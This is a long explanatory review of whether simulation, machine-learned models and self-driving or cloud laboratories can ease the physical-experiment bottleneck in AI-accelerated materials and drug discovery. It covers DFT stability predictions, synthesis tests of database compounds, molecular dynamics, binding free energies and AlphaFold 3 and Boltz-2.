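# Simulation, self-driving laboratories and cloud laboratories as replies to the experimental bottleneck objection

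## The objection that experiments set the pace of science, and the replies

Much of natural science advances through physical experiments. A chemist who wants to know whether a molecule will work as a drug has to make and test it. An engineer who wants a better battery has to mix the powders, build the cell and charge it a few hundred times. A standing objection to forecasts that artificial intelligence (AI) will make science many times faster is that these tests still take time, money and manual work, though software may produce hypotheses and read data far faster than people can. The experimental bottleneck is the limit that physical experiments place on the speed of research.

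Even writers who expect a great acceleration tend to accept that the limit exists, but they disagree with the sceptics about how large it is and how far simulation, robots and better planning can shrink it.

### The objection

Even if a laboratory could get as many expert hypotheses, protocols and analyses as it wanted within the hour, at almost no cost, it would still have to order the reagents, run the synthesis, wait for the cells to grow and queue for the instrument. If the product were a medicine, doctors would then have to follow patients for years.

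In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories* (*Daedalus*, 2026), the MIT chemical engineer Connor Coley calls the distance between a proposed molecule and a tested one the "execution gap". He argues that AI has already sped up the design of molecules, so ideas are no longer in short supply. Chemists can need months or years to synthesise a single difficult molecule, and the designs that score best in software often disappoint once made.

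As a graduate student, Coley wrote software to plan syntheses and built machines to carry them out. One large collaboration ended with a robotic platform that made drug molecules by routes AI had designed. He writes that the platform worked, but only within narrow boundaries. He compares today's AI-generated recipes to the classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, where the steps that seem too obvious to write down are the ones that go wrong. In a chemistry laboratory, those steps include handling sticky powders and viscous liquids. Coley argues from experience and gives no figures for where a project's time goes. He also excludes clinical trials in a footnote, so for medicines the full wait is longer than the one he describes.

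Generating more hypotheses can even make the bottleneck worse. Anima Anandkumar (2026), in *How Do We Build AI to Push the Frontiers of Scientific Discovery?*, compares discovery to looking for a needle in a haystack, where an AI system that only generates hypotheses adds more hay. If software produces a hundred times as many candidates and the share of good ones stays the same, the laboratory must either run a hundred times as many tests or discard most candidates untested.

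The most systematic account of the limits comes from an optimist. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), borrows a question from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and more pilots are no use once the planes run out. Amodei, who is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks in the same way what runs short when intelligence is plentiful, and he lists five things:

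- the speed of the outside world, since cells, animals and machinery run at their own pace;
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where clever theorists lack the accelerator results that would decide between their theories;
- intrinsic complexity, because nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead;
- constraints from humans, such as the law on clinical trials and people's habits;
- physical laws.

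The objection rests mainly on the first item. Cultures and chemical reactions can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and studies in people years or decades. Researchers often need many such experiments, each building on the last. Amodei concludes that a large project, such as a cure for cancer, may have a minimum duration that more intelligence cannot reduce.

But he does not think this minimum explains the present pace of biology. By his estimate, more than half of the field's progress comes from roughly one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so the discoveries seem to him to depend on skill rather than on waiting for long experiments to finish. Some of the discoveries also came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR, a part of the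 bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

If that is right, much of the delay in science is time spent thinking, and the objection starts from a false premise. But the evidence is thin. It consists of famous successes picked out in hindsight, and part of the delay with CRISPR was spent on experiments, in which microbiologists established what the system does in bacteria.

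### The replies

Anandkumar accepts the objection and concludes that AI should reduce the need for experiments. She thinks models that compute physics might do this, but language models that reason from text will not. Her example is bacteria that swim upstream through a medical catheter and infect the patient.

Her team trained neural operators to simulate where the bacteria go. These are networks that learn to solve the equations of processes such as fluid flow much faster than conventional numerical methods. The team used them to design a channel shape that blocks the bacteria. The new catheter cut contamination by two orders of magnitude, and the team needed only one set of physical experiments, to validate the finished design.

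Researchers can use simulation in two ways, which require different amounts of trust. They can use a computed prediction to decide which experiments to run (simulation as filter) or accept the prediction in place of the experiment (simulation as substitute). In the catheter project, computation replaced the usual rounds of trial and error, but a physical test still determined whether the result was any good. The project was also well suited to simulation because physicists have long known the equations of fluid flow, whereas there are no comparable equations for a living cell.

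A second reply, which Amodei suggests in a footnote, is that AI could design experiments better and learn more from a first round, so that the second can go straight to the key questions. The idea is older than the present AI boom. *ChemOS* (2020), which presents software for running automated laboratories, contrasts closed-loop experimentation with combinatorial chemistry, where researchers fix the whole series of experiments before starting. In a closed loop, an algorithm updates a model after each measurement and uses it to recommend the next experiment. Some defenders of rapid acceleration go further and hold that a sufficiently intelligent experimenter would need far fewer experiments.

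For the physical work of experiments, Amodei asks readers to picture AI as a "virtual biologist" that controls laboratory robots or tells people what to do, as a professor directs graduate students. AI companies have begun to build such arrangements. OpenAI concedes in a 2026 report on a medicinal chemistry project that reasoning alone cannot measure progress in that field. It describes connecting its model GPT-5.4 to Maria, a chemistry AI with its own high-throughput laboratory, built by the company Molecule.one. One commenter discussing Amodei's essay on the forum LessWrong guessed that human-like robots would speed up physical experimentation at least tenfold compared with working through people, but offered no calculation.

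Finally, a laboratory can run many experiments at once. Amodei thinks that most of the big discoveries in biology do not depend on one another, so separate teams of AI systems could pursue them in parallel. This is one reason he guesses that progress could speed up at least tenfold. He is even open to a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. The average rate is much the same, but he thinks a single year is too short because researchers would still have to repeat and revise their experiments some minimum number of times, and each repetition takes a while. He adds that constraints can loosen over the years. For example, a new method might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals.

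### Automated, cloud and self-driving laboratories

The replies about choice and automation both depend on new kinds of laboratory, whose names overlap heavily. These laboratories can be usefully distinguished by who or what chooses the next experiment and by where the user is.

Ordinary laboratory automation handles samples and liquids, while people decide what to test and what the results mean. Jay Fox and Jeffery Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, include in this category both single instruments, such as machines that dispense liquids, and workcells, in which a robot carries samples between several instruments in a fixed sequence. Drug companies have long used workcells to screen large collections of compounds.

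A cloud laboratory is a shared automated facility whose users send instructions remotely and get data back. Alexander Tobias and Adam Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, describe it as remote control by subscription. It does not have to choose which experiments to run. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) classifies Emerald Cloud Lab, a commercial example, as an autonomous laboratory, although its users configure their own experiments through a web console or in code.

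In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses each experiment based on earlier results and robots carry it out. "Autonomous laboratory" usually means the same thing. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) calls automation self-driving only when the selection and interpretation of experiments are part of a closed cycle. The software uses existing knowledge to select an experiment, then translates it into a protocol for the robots to execute. It then analyses the data, updates its model and begins again.

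A self-driving laboratory does not require a modern AI system. Tobias and Wahab date the first published one for optimising chemical reactions to 1988. A robotic arm moved the materials, a spectrophotometer followed the reaction between an acid and various drug molecules, and the system adjusted the amount of acid or the reaction time to raise the yield. People may still handle samples in a laboratory described as self-driving. *What is missing in autonomous discovery* (2023) extends the term to semi-automated platforms, provided that they process their own results and use them to guide later experiments.

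The numbered "levels of autonomy" differ from one scale to another. Fox and Martens place cloud laboratories at Level 3 and self-driving ones at Levels 4 and 5, but Tobias and Wahab use a scale on which a laboratory counts as self-driving from Level 3. The two types can also be combined, with an algorithm choosing the experiments and a cloud laboratory running them.

### Counting the time of a campaign

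Amdahl's law gives the objection its simplest arithmetic. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, argued in 1967 that the part of a job that nobody can speed up soon dominates the total. Let *f* be the share of research time that goes into physical work, and let thinking become *s* times faster. The whole then speeds up by

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*).

As *s* grows without limit, the overall speed-up approaches 1/*f*. If physical work takes 20% of the time, infinitely fast thinking gives at most a fivefold speed-up.

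The law assumes that the amount of physical work stays the same, and this is exactly what the replies deny. To see what each of them changes, it helps to split the time of a campaign, meaning a series of experiments run towards one goal. The split below is plain bookkeeping and not an established formula:

campaign time = *R* × *t*

*R* = the larger of *D* and *N* / (*B* × *y*)

Here *t* is the length of a round, which is one pass through planning, preparing, running, measuring and interpreting a batch of experiments. *R* is the number of rounds, *B* is the batch size, or number of experiments per round, and *N* is the number of usable results the campaign needs. The usable fraction, *y*, is the share of attempted experiments that yield a valid, interpretable result. A clear negative result counts as usable, but a run that fails because of a clogged tube does not. The serial depth, *D*, is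 the smallest number of rounds the campaign needs because later experiments depend on earlier results.

A hypothetical campaign needs 200 usable results. It runs 20 experiments per round and loses half to faults, so it needs 20 rounds. Its serial depth is 5, meaning that at least 5 rounds must run in sequence however large each round is. Each round takes four days of planning and interpretation and one day of physical work, so the campaign lasts 100 days. If planning and interpretation were instant, the campaign would take 20 days, which is the fivefold limit given by Amdahl's law. If the laboratory also bought enough equipment to run 80 experiments per round, it would get 40 usable results a round and finish in 5 rounds, or 5 days. More equipment would not shorten the campaign further, because 5 rounds is the minimum.

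| Reply | What it improves | What it can worsen or leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation as filter | Lowers *N*: fewer candidates need a test | A wrong prediction discards a good candidate |
| Simulation as substitute | Lowers *N*, and *D* where the replaced experiment was a link in the chain | An undetected error misdirects later rounds |
| Better choice of experiments | Lowers *N* | Can raise *D*, since each choice waits for a result |
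| Automation | Shortens *t*; can raise *B* | Can lower *y* when the robot meets a fault |
| Running many at once | Raises *B* | Leaves *D* alone |

In the third row, two of the replies conflict. If researchers fix all their experiments in advance, as in combinatorial chemistry, the serial depth is one and they can run everything together, but many of the tests will be uninformative. An algorithm that picks one experiment at a time may need far fewer tests, but it has to wait for each result before picking the next. Which plan finishes first depends on how much equipment the laboratory has and how long a round takes.

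Fox and Martens note that clogs, precipitates and contamination, which experienced technicians handle routinely, can easily disrupt autonomous platforms. If a robot halves the length of a round but also halves the usable fraction, it saves no time unless serial depth was the constraint. Robots can shorten the gaps between steps and work through the night, but they do little to reduce the running time inside *t*, such as the week a culture might need to grow.

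The formula's simplifications mostly make the laboratory look faster than it is. The formula treats all rounds as equally long, assumes that larger batches don't lengthen a round, and gives the fewest rounds possible, although in practice equipment may sit idle when experiments depend on earlier results. It can also understate the laboratory's speed, because a laboratory can sometimes begin one round before the last has ended. Even so, the arithmetic supports Coley's insistence that experiments per day is the wrong measure of an autonomous laboratory. A machine can run many experiments a day while using its batches on unusable samples or on questions that nobody needed to ask. Coley would judge it by how much it speeds up learning, through faster loops and fewer dead ends.

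## Simulating materials

Anandkumar bases her case for simulation on the fact that physicists know the equation that governs ordinary matter but can rarely solve it. She writes that current numerical methods would take longer than the age of the universe to solve Schrödinger's equation exactly for a molecule with about a hundred electrons. Scientists therefore rely on approximations, many of which are still too slow to be practical. She thinks neural networks can learn approximations that are more accurate and need less computation, and she reports that neural operators already run ten thousand to a million times faster than the conventional solvers they replace.

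Anandkumar's hope that simulation will replace experiments depends on developers building known physical laws into their models, because models that learn only from data extrapolate badly and tend to be overconfident. Engineers could then check a design against those laws and make fewer prototypes, or none.

Materials science is a fair place to test the idea, because chemists have computed the energies of crystals for decades and keep the results in large public databases. People can use such a database as a filter for experiments or as a substitute for them. A laboratory that picks twenty entries and tries to make them is using it as a filter, and a wrong prediction leads to a failed synthesis or a missed material. If people instead count the entries as discovered materials, the database becomes a substitute, and a wrong prediction stays in the record until somebody tries to make the compound.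 The review *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line, counting a simulation as no more than "enabling" if nobody measured the physical outcome.

### From an energy to a predicted compound

Most of these databases rely on density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method for computing the energies of molecules and solids from quantum mechanics. DFT works with the density of electrons at each point in space rather than following every electron separately. Nobody knows the exact rule that turns this density into an energy, so each calculation uses an approximate rule, called a functional. The large databases mostly use PBE, a functional from 1996. SCAN and its variant r2SCAN are newer and usually more accurate, but take more computing time.

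To judge a new crystal, a researcher proposes an arrangement of atoms and lets the program shift them until the forces on them vanish. The program then gives the energy of the relaxed crystal, *E*. For a compound with *m* atoms of element A and *n* atoms of element B, the formation energy per atom is

*E*f = [*E*(AₘBₙ) − *m* *E*(A) − *n* *E*(B)] / (*m* + *n*)

where *E*(A) and *E*(B) are the energies per atom of the pure elements. A negative value means that the compound has less energy than the separate elements. The usual unit is the millielectronvolt (meV) per atom. For scale, the thermal energy of an atom at room temperature is about 25 meV.

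A negative formation energy is not enough for stability, because the compound must also have a lower energy than every mixture of other substances with the same overall composition. Suppose the compound AB has a formation energy of −500 meV per atom, and a chemist proposes A₃B. A mixture of pure A and AB with the same composition as A₃B has −250 meV per atom. If A₃B has a formation energy of −220, it lies 30 meV per atom above that mixture and should decompose into it, although it is far more stable than the elements. At −270 it would be stable.

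The convex hull is the lowest line that joins the phases from below without bending inwards on a plot of formation energy against composition for every known phase. A compound on the hull is calculated to be stable. A compound's energy above the hull is the energy per atom it would release by decomposing.

The prediction can be wrong if the list of competing phases is incomplete or the energies are inaccurate. *Aligning Heterogeneous DFT Datasets* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared computed and measured formation energies for 1,234 compounds and found a mean error of 164 meV per atom for PBE and 87 meV per atom for r2SCAN. *Technical Note on Matlantis PFP v9* (2026) gives similar r2SCAN errors of 80 and 84 meV per atom for two groups of crystals.

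Some of the error cancels when compounds are compared with other compounds instead of with elements. Aduru (2026), in *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts*, cites a study of 646 decomposition reactions in which the mean error was 70 meV per atom for PBE and 59 for SCAN. Both errors are still larger than the few tens of meV that often separate a stable compound from an unstable one.

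PBE can make a stable material look unstable, or an unstable one look stable. In the calculations by Huang and colleagues, PBE puts the common iron ore Fe₂O₃ 16.7 meV per atom above the hull, so a laboratory that filtered strictly on PBE stability would discard it. *Predicting Novel Stable Materials for Experimental Synthesis* (2026) gives an example of the opposite mistake. PBE predicts that the nickel chloride NiCl₃ is stable, but SCAN puts it 109 meV above the hull, and experiments have found only NiCl₂. When the same team rechecked 166 promising candidates with SCAN, 109 remained stable. The large databases add empirical corrections to their PBE energies to reduce such errors.

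### Machine-learned potentials

The computing time DFT needs rises steeply with the number of atoms. A machine-learned interatomic potential is a model trained on the energies and forces from many DFT calculations. It predicts the energy and the force on each atom from the atoms' elements and positions, without solving the equations of quantum mechanics. Because it works mainly from each atom's surroundings, its computing time rises only in proportion to the number of atoms. "Universal" versions cover most of the periodic table.

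In *ILMlip*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) describe a small model that can follow 10,000 copper atoms for a nanosecond, or a million steps, in under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. It runs 920 times faster than MACE-OMAT-0, an established learned potential. This compares two learned potentials, so it is not the speedup over DFT. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) write in *FACTO* that learned potentials extend simulation to scales that direct quantum calculations such as DFT cannot handle.

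The field mostly measures accuracy with a benchmark called Matbench Discovery. *A framework to evaluate machine learning crystal stability predictions* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a test of models that screen crystals before DFT. Each model relaxes about 256,000 hypothetical crystals and sorts them into stable and unstable at absolute zero. The main score, F1, combines the share of the model's "stable" predictions that are correct with the share of stable crystals it finds, and a perfect score is 1. Hänseroth and Dreßler report that the best score rose from 0.57 to 0.935 in the roughly three years to November 2026. If the two shares are equal, a score of 0.935 means that about one in fifteen of the crystals the model calls stable is unstable.

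This test scores models against DFT calculations. A model with a perfect score would reproduce DFT's results, including its errors, and the score does not measure how many of the crystals a chemist could make. According to Matbench Discovery's website, early models with an F1 of about 0.6 found up to five times as many stable crystals in their first 10,000 picks as random selection would. That saves DFT calculations, but it saves laboratory work only if DFT is right about the crystals that remain.

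Learned potentials perform less well on systems other than the relaxed crystals on which the benchmark ranks them. Liu and colleagues point out that in a simulation that runs over time, small errors can make the whole simulation inaccurate, because each predicted force determines where the atoms go next. Hänseroth and Dreßler predicted the melting points of seven metals and salts to within 58 K on average, but their predicted densities for molten alkali chlorides were 11 to 18% too low. They attribute part of that error to the DFT data, since PBE without a correction for weak attractions between atoms is known to underestimate the density of these liquids.

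### What the calculation leaves out

A hull calculation describes a perfect, ordered crystal at absolute zero, but the heat of a furnace favours disorder. If two elements share a set of sites equally and at random, the standard formula for ideal mixing gives a drop in free energy of *k*T ln 2 for each atom on those sites, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV, easily enough to reverse a small energy advantage for the ordered crystal. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the main archive of measured crystals, have some disorder of this kind, but the prediction databases use hulls computed from ordered cells.

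The hull also does not account for reaction kinetics. Diamond has slightly more energy than graphite at ordinary pressure but does not turn into it, because the atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier. In a synthesis, the same effect can stop a mixture at an intermediate compound, so that the stable one never forms. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) therefore treats energy above the hull as a guide only to the upper bound of what chemists can make.

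A compound that forms as predicted may still lack the predicted properties. Missing or misplaced atoms can strongly affect how well a semiconductor conducts. Processing also matters. The hardness of steel, for example, depends on how fast it cools. More elaborate calculations can include temperature, liquids and mixed phases, but researchers cannot yet run them for every possible combination of elements.

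### GNoME and MatterGen

Energy calculations that take little compute have made it possible to produce enormous numbers of candidates. The best-known list comes from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project published in 2023. Aykol (2024), in slides for the company, describes the steps, in which software proposes crystals, a learned model filters them, and DFT, a second and better calculation, confirms the survivors. The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable relative to the compounds already in the Materials Project, a public database. Once the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 new entries remained on the hull. More than half of these came from partly replacing elements in known crystals.

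DeepMind's researchers checked how far the result depended on the functional. They recomputed part of the list with r2SCAN and reported that 84% of the new compounds of two or three elements stayed stable, as did 86.8% of the four-element compounds they tested. Aduru broke down the results by chemistry for the 139,541 recomputed materials that DeepMind released. Overall, about 13% were no longer stable, but the share ranged from 4.0% for four-element metallic compounds without rare earths or 3d metals (the row of the periodic table from scandium to zinc) to 30.7% for four-element oxides with a 3d metal and no rare earth. Aduru is the preprint's only author, and DeepMind didn't say how it chose the recomputed subset. The preprint gives laboratories a reason to recompute the oxides before trying to make them, but it can't show how many GNoME compounds exist, because it only compares one calculation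 with another.

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, looked for compounds on the list that were at once new, credible and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any. Their standard is much stricter than GNoME's, since a compound can be on the hull and have no use, but it is the relevant one if the 381,000 are taken to be discoveries. GNoME can still be valuable as a list of candidates if its hit rate is high enough, which the critique doesn't measure.

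Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals directly, much as image generators produce pictures. The preprint *MatterGen* (2023) describes training it on 607,684 stable structures with up to 20 atoms each, and scores it by the share of its output that is stable, unique and novel, where "stable" again means close to a computed hull. The team later synthesized one of MatterGen's proposals, TaCr₂O₆. In *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, Juelsholt (2026) objects that this compound was already in MatterGen's training data. The predicted crystal had tantalum and chromium on separate sites, but in the sample they shared sites, and chemists had already made that disordered compound in 1971. Juelsholt sees this as a general fault of software that handles only ordered crystals, which can mistake a known disordered compound for a new ordered one, though one example cannot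 show how common the mistake is.

### Thirty-four predictions in an arc furnace

Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) at the University of Florida tested such predictions directly in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*. They chose 34 three-element compounds that the Materials Project, the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD) or the Alexandria database listed on or very near the hull. They tried to make all of them by arc melting, which they chose because it is cheap and fast and needs little trial and error. An electric arc melts pieces of the elements together under argon, for 15 to 30 seconds at a time. The team turned each button of metal over and remelted it several times.

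Even so, the team had to make 59 buttons for the 34 compositions, partly because they weighed some ingredients inaccurately or too much material evaporated. The researchers heated eight of the samples to 1,000 °C for a week to give the atoms time to settle into position. They then used X-ray diffraction to identify what they had made, fitting both ordered and disordered models to the patterns.

They counted a prediction as a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. Three predictions succeeded: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Each compound made up more than 90% of its sample by weight. A fourth, YCoSi₃, was a partial success. A 1974 study had listed its composition without a structure, and the compound formed in an ordered structure 8 meV per atom higher in energy than the predicted one.

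Four more targets formed an ordered compound at the right composition but do not count as clear discoveries. In YAl₃Cu₂, the aluminium and copper mostly took their predicted places, but the same structure type was already known with the proportions of the two metals reversed. YSnCu, ScCrC₂ and YCoSi turned out to be known compounds, and YCoSi formed in its known structure, not the predicted one. The team had screened its targets against the databases but found the old papers only in a later, more thorough search. The Materials Project had labelled YSnCu "theoretical".

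The other 26 failed in several ways:

- Ten formed a disordered version of the predicted crystal, with two or more elements sharing sites.
- One formed a different solid solution, unrelated to the predicted structure.
- Eleven separated into several phases, mostly known compounds.
- Four gave diffraction patterns that ruled out the prediction but that the team could not explain.

Disorder was the most predictable of these failures. The researchers had access to a model that estimates, from a material's composition alone, how likely its elements are to share a site. None of the 14 targets with an estimate above 50% formed, and nine of them produced the disordered version instead. Two of the samples heated for a week still lacked the predicted order, so the disordered form may be the stable one at that temperature.

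When a sample separates into other phases, the hull may have omitted a competing phase, the calculated energies may have been wrong, or heat and kinetics may have caused the separation. Disagreement between the databases is a reason to suspect the energies and the hulls. Of the 31 targets that appear in more than one database, 14 are stable in one and unstable in another. For two platinum-rich compounds, the databases differ by about 100 meV per atom.

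The count of three could be slightly too low. For three of the compounds in the disordered group, X-rays could not distinguish the predicted structure from its disordered version, because elements such as iron and cobalt scatter X-rays almost identically. Some failed targets might also form by a slower method than arc melting. But the success standard is generous in one respect, because a structure passes if any of the three databases predicted it. GdPt₂Ge, for example, did not form the structure predicted by OQMD, the database from which the team had selected it. These details could change the success rate by several percentage points, but most of the predictions failed however they are counted.

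### Why the success rates differ

Earlier tests, which Di Gianluca and colleagues review, produced anything from complete failure to almost complete success.

| Test | Where the targets came from | Attempted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gautier and colleagues (2015) | Own calculations, for one well-understood chemical family | 16 | 15 formed as predicted, all unreported |
| Narayan and colleagues (2016) | Own calculations, for sulfides and selenides in systems with no known three-element compound | 15 | None formed |
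| Prein and colleagues (2025) | Public databases | 16 | 7 formed, 6 of them already reported |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | Public databases | 34 | 3 by the strict standard; 8 with known compounds and other ordered structures included |

Success rates vary partly because teams define success differently. The Florida team's rate is 9% by the strict standard, but 24% if known compounds and unpredicted ordered structures count. The team at Berkeley's self-driving A-Lab, which ran the largest test of database predictions, reported a much higher rate, but it accepted partly disordered versions of its targets, and other chemists dispute that its compounds were new.

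The choice of targets probably matters more. Gautier's team limited itself to compounds of three elements in equal proportions with 18 valence electrons per formula unit, a family where chemists have good intuitions about stability. The six products that came out pure lay at least 130 meV per atom below the hull of their competitors, about five times the typical margin of the compounds that formed in Florida, so an error of 70 meV would still leave them predicted stable. Most of the products also had a low estimated chance of disorder.

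Sorting the Florida targets by how the team picked them supports the same conclusion. Ten came from three-element systems with no reported three-element compound, as in Narayan's test, and again none formed. One explanation is that these systems contain no such compounds, although nine of the ten targets also had a high estimated chance of disorder. Sixteen came from systems with exactly one reported three-element compound, and these included all three clear discoveries. The remaining eight, most of which the team had picked for low disorder, did best. Five formed an ordered compound, but three of those were already known. A high success rate can therefore mean that the method mostly leads to compounds chemists had already made.

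### Better filters, and experiments saved

Some researchers try to predict synthesizability directly by training models on which compounds chemists have made. These models lack good negative examples, because chemists seldom publish failed syntheses and a failure does not prove that a compound is impossible, since another method might work. Prein's team used a pipeline of this kind to choose its 16 targets, and six of its seven successes were already in the literature. This fits Di Gianluca and colleagues' worry that most such models, including the disorder model they used, face their hardest test on compositions that nobody has examined, because developers train them on compounds that already exist.

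Smit and Garcia (2026) argue in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that data in materials science are too scarce and synthesis too complex for AI to succeed without chemical insight. Gautier's project used such insight, and it is the clearest case here in which computation saved laboratory work. The chosen family had 483 possible compositions, 400 of which nobody had reported. The team computed which were stable and found 15 new compounds in 16 attempts, so very little laboratory effort was wasted. The number of experiments saved is unknown, because nobody knows how many of the 400 would have formed if chemists had tried them all.

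The Florida results suggest how a filter that takes little compute might do something similar for the public databases. To pass, a target needed an estimated chance of disorder below 20%, an energy below the OQMD hull, and a structure that does not collapse when its atoms vibrate. The team checked the last criterion with a learned potential, so the filter needed no new DFT calculations. Eleven of the 34 targets passed, and eight of those formed an ordered compound, while none of the other 23 did. A laboratory with this filter could have made the same eight compounds with about a third of the attempts, though only three of them were clear discoveries. However, the team chose the criteria after seeing the results, and a filter fitted to 34 cases will probably do worse on new ones.

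## Simulating molecules and proteins

Chemists can model a crystal by computing its lowest-energy arrangement of atoms and mostly ignoring motion. Proteins and drugs work in warm water, where they bend, collide and separate, so a molecule's shape and how long it holds that shape both matter. Researchers can simulate this motion using physics, or they can train a neural network on past experiments to predict the outcome directly. The second approach is less general, but in the design of new proteins it has produced the best evidence that computation can replace laboratory tests.

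### Molecular dynamics

Molecular dynamics computes how every atom in a system moves. The user supplies starting coordinates, often from an X-ray structure, and surrounds the molecule with water. The program gives the atoms random velocities that suit the temperature and then repeats three operations:

1. It computes the force on each atom from a force field, a set of simple formulas in which bonds act like springs, charges attract or repel, and atoms that come too close push each other away.
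2. It divides the force by the atom's mass to get the acceleration.
3. It moves the atom forward by a short time step, Δt.

In one common version, the new position is

*x*(t + Δt) = 2*x*(t) − *x*(t − Δt) + (*F*/*m*) Δt²

where *F* is the force and *m* the mass. The step has to be very short, because bonds to hydrogen vibrate about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds). If the step is much longer than one or two femtoseconds, the atoms overshoot and the simulation breaks down.

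Some proteins take a millisecond to fold or change shape. Simulating a millisecond at one femtosecond per step takes 10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁵ = 10¹² steps, or about 32 years on a computer that runs a thousand steps a second. More processors help only up to a point. The atoms can be divided among them, but the time steps must still run one after another because each starts from the positions the previous one produced.

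Most simulations therefore cover nanoseconds to microseconds. In 2010, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research simulated about a millisecond of a small protein's motion on Anton, a supercomputer they had built for such simulations. Some drugs stay bound to their targets for hours, which is millions of times longer.

A single long run is also not enough. Wan, Bhati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rapid, accurate, precise and reproducible ligand–protein binding free energy prediction* that molecular dynamics is chaotic, so a tiny change in the starting conditions leads to a very different trajectory. They favour averaging many runs, which can at least be done at the same time.

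### The free energy of binding

Most drugs work by binding to a protein. Chemists describe the strength of binding by the dissociation constant, *K*d, which is the concentration at which the drug occupies half of the protein molecules. A lower *K*d means tighter binding, and good drugs often have values in the nanomolar range (billionths of a mole per litre). The corresponding free energy is

Δ*G* = *RT* ln *K*d

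where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature, and *K*d is in moles per litre.

Simulating a drug as it enters and leaves its pocket many times would take far too long. Free-energy perturbation avoids this by using the fact that a free energy depends only on the start and end states, so the path between them can be physically impossible. To compare drug A with a close relative B, the program turns A into B in small stages, for example by fading out a hydrogen atom while a chlorine atom fades in. It does this once in water and once in the protein's pocket. The difference in binding is then

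ΔΔ*G* = Δ*G*(A→B in the protein) − Δ*G*(A→B in water).

In *Large Scale Study of Ligand–Protein Relative Binding Free Energy Calculations*, Bhati and Coveney (2022) ran more than 500 ligand transformations on 14 proteins. They write that unresolved problems still limit the practical use of these methods.

Errors in free energy are easier to judge when converted to errors in binding strength. *Decoding the dark proteome* (2025) uses a conversion of 1.364 kcal/mol for each tenfold change in *K*d at 25 °C. An error of 0.5 kcal/mol therefore changes the predicted *K*d by a factor of 2.3, an error of 1 kcal/mol by a factor of 5.4, and an error of 2 kcal/mol by a factor of 29. The usual goal is an error below 1 kcal/mol, but the review *Recent Developments in Free Energy Calculations for Drug Discovery* (2021) describes such accuracy as still not typical. Even a calculation that just met the goal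 could predict a *K*d of 10 nanomolar for a drug whose true *K*d was about 2 or 54 nanomolar.

Measurements also have errors. Ross, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *The maximal and current accuracy of rigorous protein-ligand binding free energy calculations*, surveyed how well laboratories reproduce one another's measurements of relative affinity and found wide variation. Most of the team work for Schrödinger, which sells free-energy software, and noisy measurements make the software's errors look more excusable. But the noise is real, and Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, gives an example. One laboratory measured the same designed protein at 26 nanomolar on one occasion and 45 on another, a difference of about 0.3 kcal/mol. Judging by this single example, a repeat measurement is still much more reliable than a typical calculation.

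A free-energy calculation can thus help a chemist drop a compound that should bind a hundred times more weakly than its relatives, but not choose between two whose binding strengths differ by a factor of two. The calculation also requires knowing how the drug sits in the protein. *Accurate calculation of the absolute free energy of binding for drug molecules* presented its results as the best accuracy one could expect. It started from crystal structures of a protein with 11 inhibitors, so someone had already done an experiment for each compound.

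### AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2024, predicts that starting structure. The user enters the protein's amino-acid sequence and the chemical structure of the ligand, the small molecule that should bind to it. The program searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences, because positions that change together in evolution often touch in the folded protein. A network trained on the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, then starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them over many passes towards a plausible complex. It also gives a confidence score. Researchers call this joint prediction of the protein's shape and the ligand's position co-folding.

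Boltz-2, an open model from June 2025, adds an estimate of how tightly the ligand binds. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), Boltz-2's developers trained it on 1.2 million measured binding values. Because these include several kinds of measurement, the output is a general score of binding strength and not strictly a *K*d.

Both models predict from patterns in earlier experiments rather than following atoms through time. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) contrast the one or two thousand parameters of a conventional energy function with the hundreds of millions in a learned structure predictor. The energy function should apply to any molecule, if only roughly, whereas the learned model may fail on molecules unlike those in its training data. Boltz-2 also draws on physics,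 however, since its training data included molecular dynamics runs and it can apply simple physical rules that keep atoms from overlapping.

The models often fail on proteins with two stable folds. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 300,000 AlphaFold predictions for 92 such proteins. The success rate was 35%, although the alternative folds had all been in the training data. The methods succeeded for one of seven proteins whose alternative fold was not in the training data.

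### Tests on unfamiliar molecules

*Boltz-2* (2025) reports that its model approaches the accuracy of free-energy perturbation on public benchmarks with a fraction of the computation. The developers removed from the training data any protein that shared at least 90% of its sequence with a test protein. This still leaves many close relatives of the test proteins in the training data, and even proteins whose sequences are much less similar can have nearly identical binding pockets.

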